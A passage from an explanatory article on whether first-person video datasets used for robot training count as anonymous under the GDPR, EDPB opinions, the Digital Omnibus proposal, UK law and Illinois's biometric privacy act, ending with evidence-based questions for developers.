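| Anybody, after an open release | Whatever a relative, a journalist or a determined stranger can do | Personal data, unless identifying anyone is very unlikely |

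The third row depends on the developer. A small robotics company may have nothing to match the video against, but a company that also runs a photo service could hold named pictures of the same people and have the computing power to compare them. If the developer is likely to pass the files to somebody who can identify the wearers, the EDPB treats the files as personal data for the developer as well.

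#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing its own version of this relative approach into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities objected. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition.

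That leaves the Recital 26 test and the court's ruling in force for now. Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign website, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. The Council's text also changes the rules on using personal data to train AI, and *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the result a massive loophole. It may soon be easier for a developer to use personal data lawfully than to prove that the data is anonymous.

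### A trained model is a separate claim

Some developers will concede that their video is personal data but say that the model trained on it is anonymous. In its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB does not accept that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting the training data from it must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining personal data through ordinary queries.

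Evidence for one kind of model doesn't transfer to another. Webster and Furon recovered names from versions of CLIP, including one trained on pictures with blurred faces. A robot controller that turns camera images into joint movements gives an attacker far fewer ways to ask about people, but a video generator trained on the same footage might reproduce somebody's kitchen. A developer should therefore show the results of extraction attempts on the model it is releasing, and a rule that the model must refuse to identify people isn't enough.

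### Britain and Illinois

The UK kept the GDPR's test for whether data is anonymous after leaving the EU. The ICO also accepts that information can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's, and it expects a motivated intruder test. Unlike EU-wide law, section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a specific criminal offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the data controller's consent, with defences for people who test whether the protection works. This is a stronger barrier than a licence term because it binds people who never signed anything, but it does little against a stranger in another country.

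The best-known biometric privacy law in the United States, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, defines biometric identifiers as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It doesn't list gait or body shape, and it excludes photographs, as well as descriptions of tattoos, height, weight and hair colour. A company that matches people by their walk or build can therefore truthfully say that it collects no biometric identifiers under Illinois law.

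The Act's list includes scans of hand geometry, and first-person video mostly shows hands. The Act probably doesn't cover the video itself, but it might cover software that measures the hands in it. Some robot datasets include the 3D position of every finger joint, and whether that counts as a scan of hand geometry is unsettled. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a federal appeals court decided that the Act didn't cover face measurements that couldn't identify anybody. A supplier could make the same argument about finger joints, but would need evidence that the measurements can't identify people. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

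The GDPR defines biometric data more broadly than Illinois law does. It includes data produced by technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics that can uniquely identify someone, so a list of numbers that identifies people by their walk would qualify. A developer holding such a list could correctly say that it has no biometric data under Illinois law, but not under the GDPR.

### The case for a strict reading and the case for a relative one

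On a strict reading, footage is anonymous only if nobody could identify the people in it. Hardly any first-person video would pass, because a relative of the wearer could recognize the kitchen. This reading is simple, and it still protects people when files leak or change hands. It also doesn't rely on a supplier's guess about what others can find out. The EDPB concedes that a supplier using the relative approach may guess wrong and conclude that data is anonymous when it isn't. The EDPB lets suppliers choose a simplified assessment that ignores differences between holders, but warns that this may go further than the law requires.

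Under the relative reading, whether data is anonymous depends on what the particular holder could realistically do to identify people. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a post on the blog digidata, argues that if the law doesn't recognize anonymization that works in context, companies will give up on it and keep processing identifiable data under more complicated arrangements. The argument has some force for robot training. A supplier that strips names, masks windows and lets only a few developers use the video on locked servers has greatly reduced the risk, and a rule that treats it like a supplier that posts everything online gives it little reason to take these steps.

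The strict and relative readings give different results only when access is limited. Once a dataset is free to download under an open licence, as HubEgo-100K and Egocentric-100K are, the people who could realistically hold it include journalists, employers, former partners and anybody with a good model. The EDPB points to an earlier case in which the court took account of investigative journalists because the EU had issued a press release they could read. An open dataset has a wider audience than that press release. A developer that relies on the relative reading should therefore be able to show who has the files. If it relies on open data, it needs evidence that would satisfy the strict reading.

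### Questions for the developer

A buyer, journalist or worker representative can ask any developer the same questions. The developer can answer each one with a document or a measurement, so a general assurance that it takes privacy seriously doesn't count as an answer.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Do you claim that nobody can link the clips, or that nobody can name the people? | A written claim with a number, such as fewer than one person in 1,000 |
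| Who has the files, and can they pass them on? | A list of recipients and the licence or contract |
| Who can connect the codes to names? | The name of whoever holds the list and the payment records, or proof of deletion |
| Do the files group clips by person, workplace or area? | The folder structure and a sample of the metadata |
| How many faces did you miss? | A hand check of randomly chosen finished clips, including mirrors and windows |
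| What did you release besides video? | A list of sensor readings, 3D maps, audio, transcripts and captions |
| Who tried to identify the wearers, and how? | A test report with the date, the models, the gallery, the number of people named and the share of names that were right |
| What did you tell the people filmed? | The consent form in their language, and interviews by someone independent of the employer |
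| Who watched the raw footage? | The contractors' names, their access rules and any logs |
| What will you do when a newer model can name someone? | A date for the next test and a procedure for withdrawing files |

A larger check gives a tighter limit on how many faces were missed. If a reviewer looks at 3,000 random clips and finds no face, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. A release the size of HubEgo-100K, which has 72,754 clips, could still include about 70 clips with a face in them. The developer could accurately say "we checked 3,000 clips and found none", but not "no faces appear".

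The answers about consent need the most scrutiny, because the developer usually relies on a supplier to obtain it, and the supplier may rely on an employer. A signed form from the Karur factory wouldn't prove much if the packer who signed it didn't know what the camera was for.

A developer that can't produce a test report can still describe its data honestly. It might write: "The wearers' faces are mostly out of frame. We removed names and blurred the faces we found. We have not tested whether someone could identify the wearers from their hands, homes or movements, and people who know them probably could." A worker deciding whether to wear the camera would learn more from this description than from the word "anonymous".
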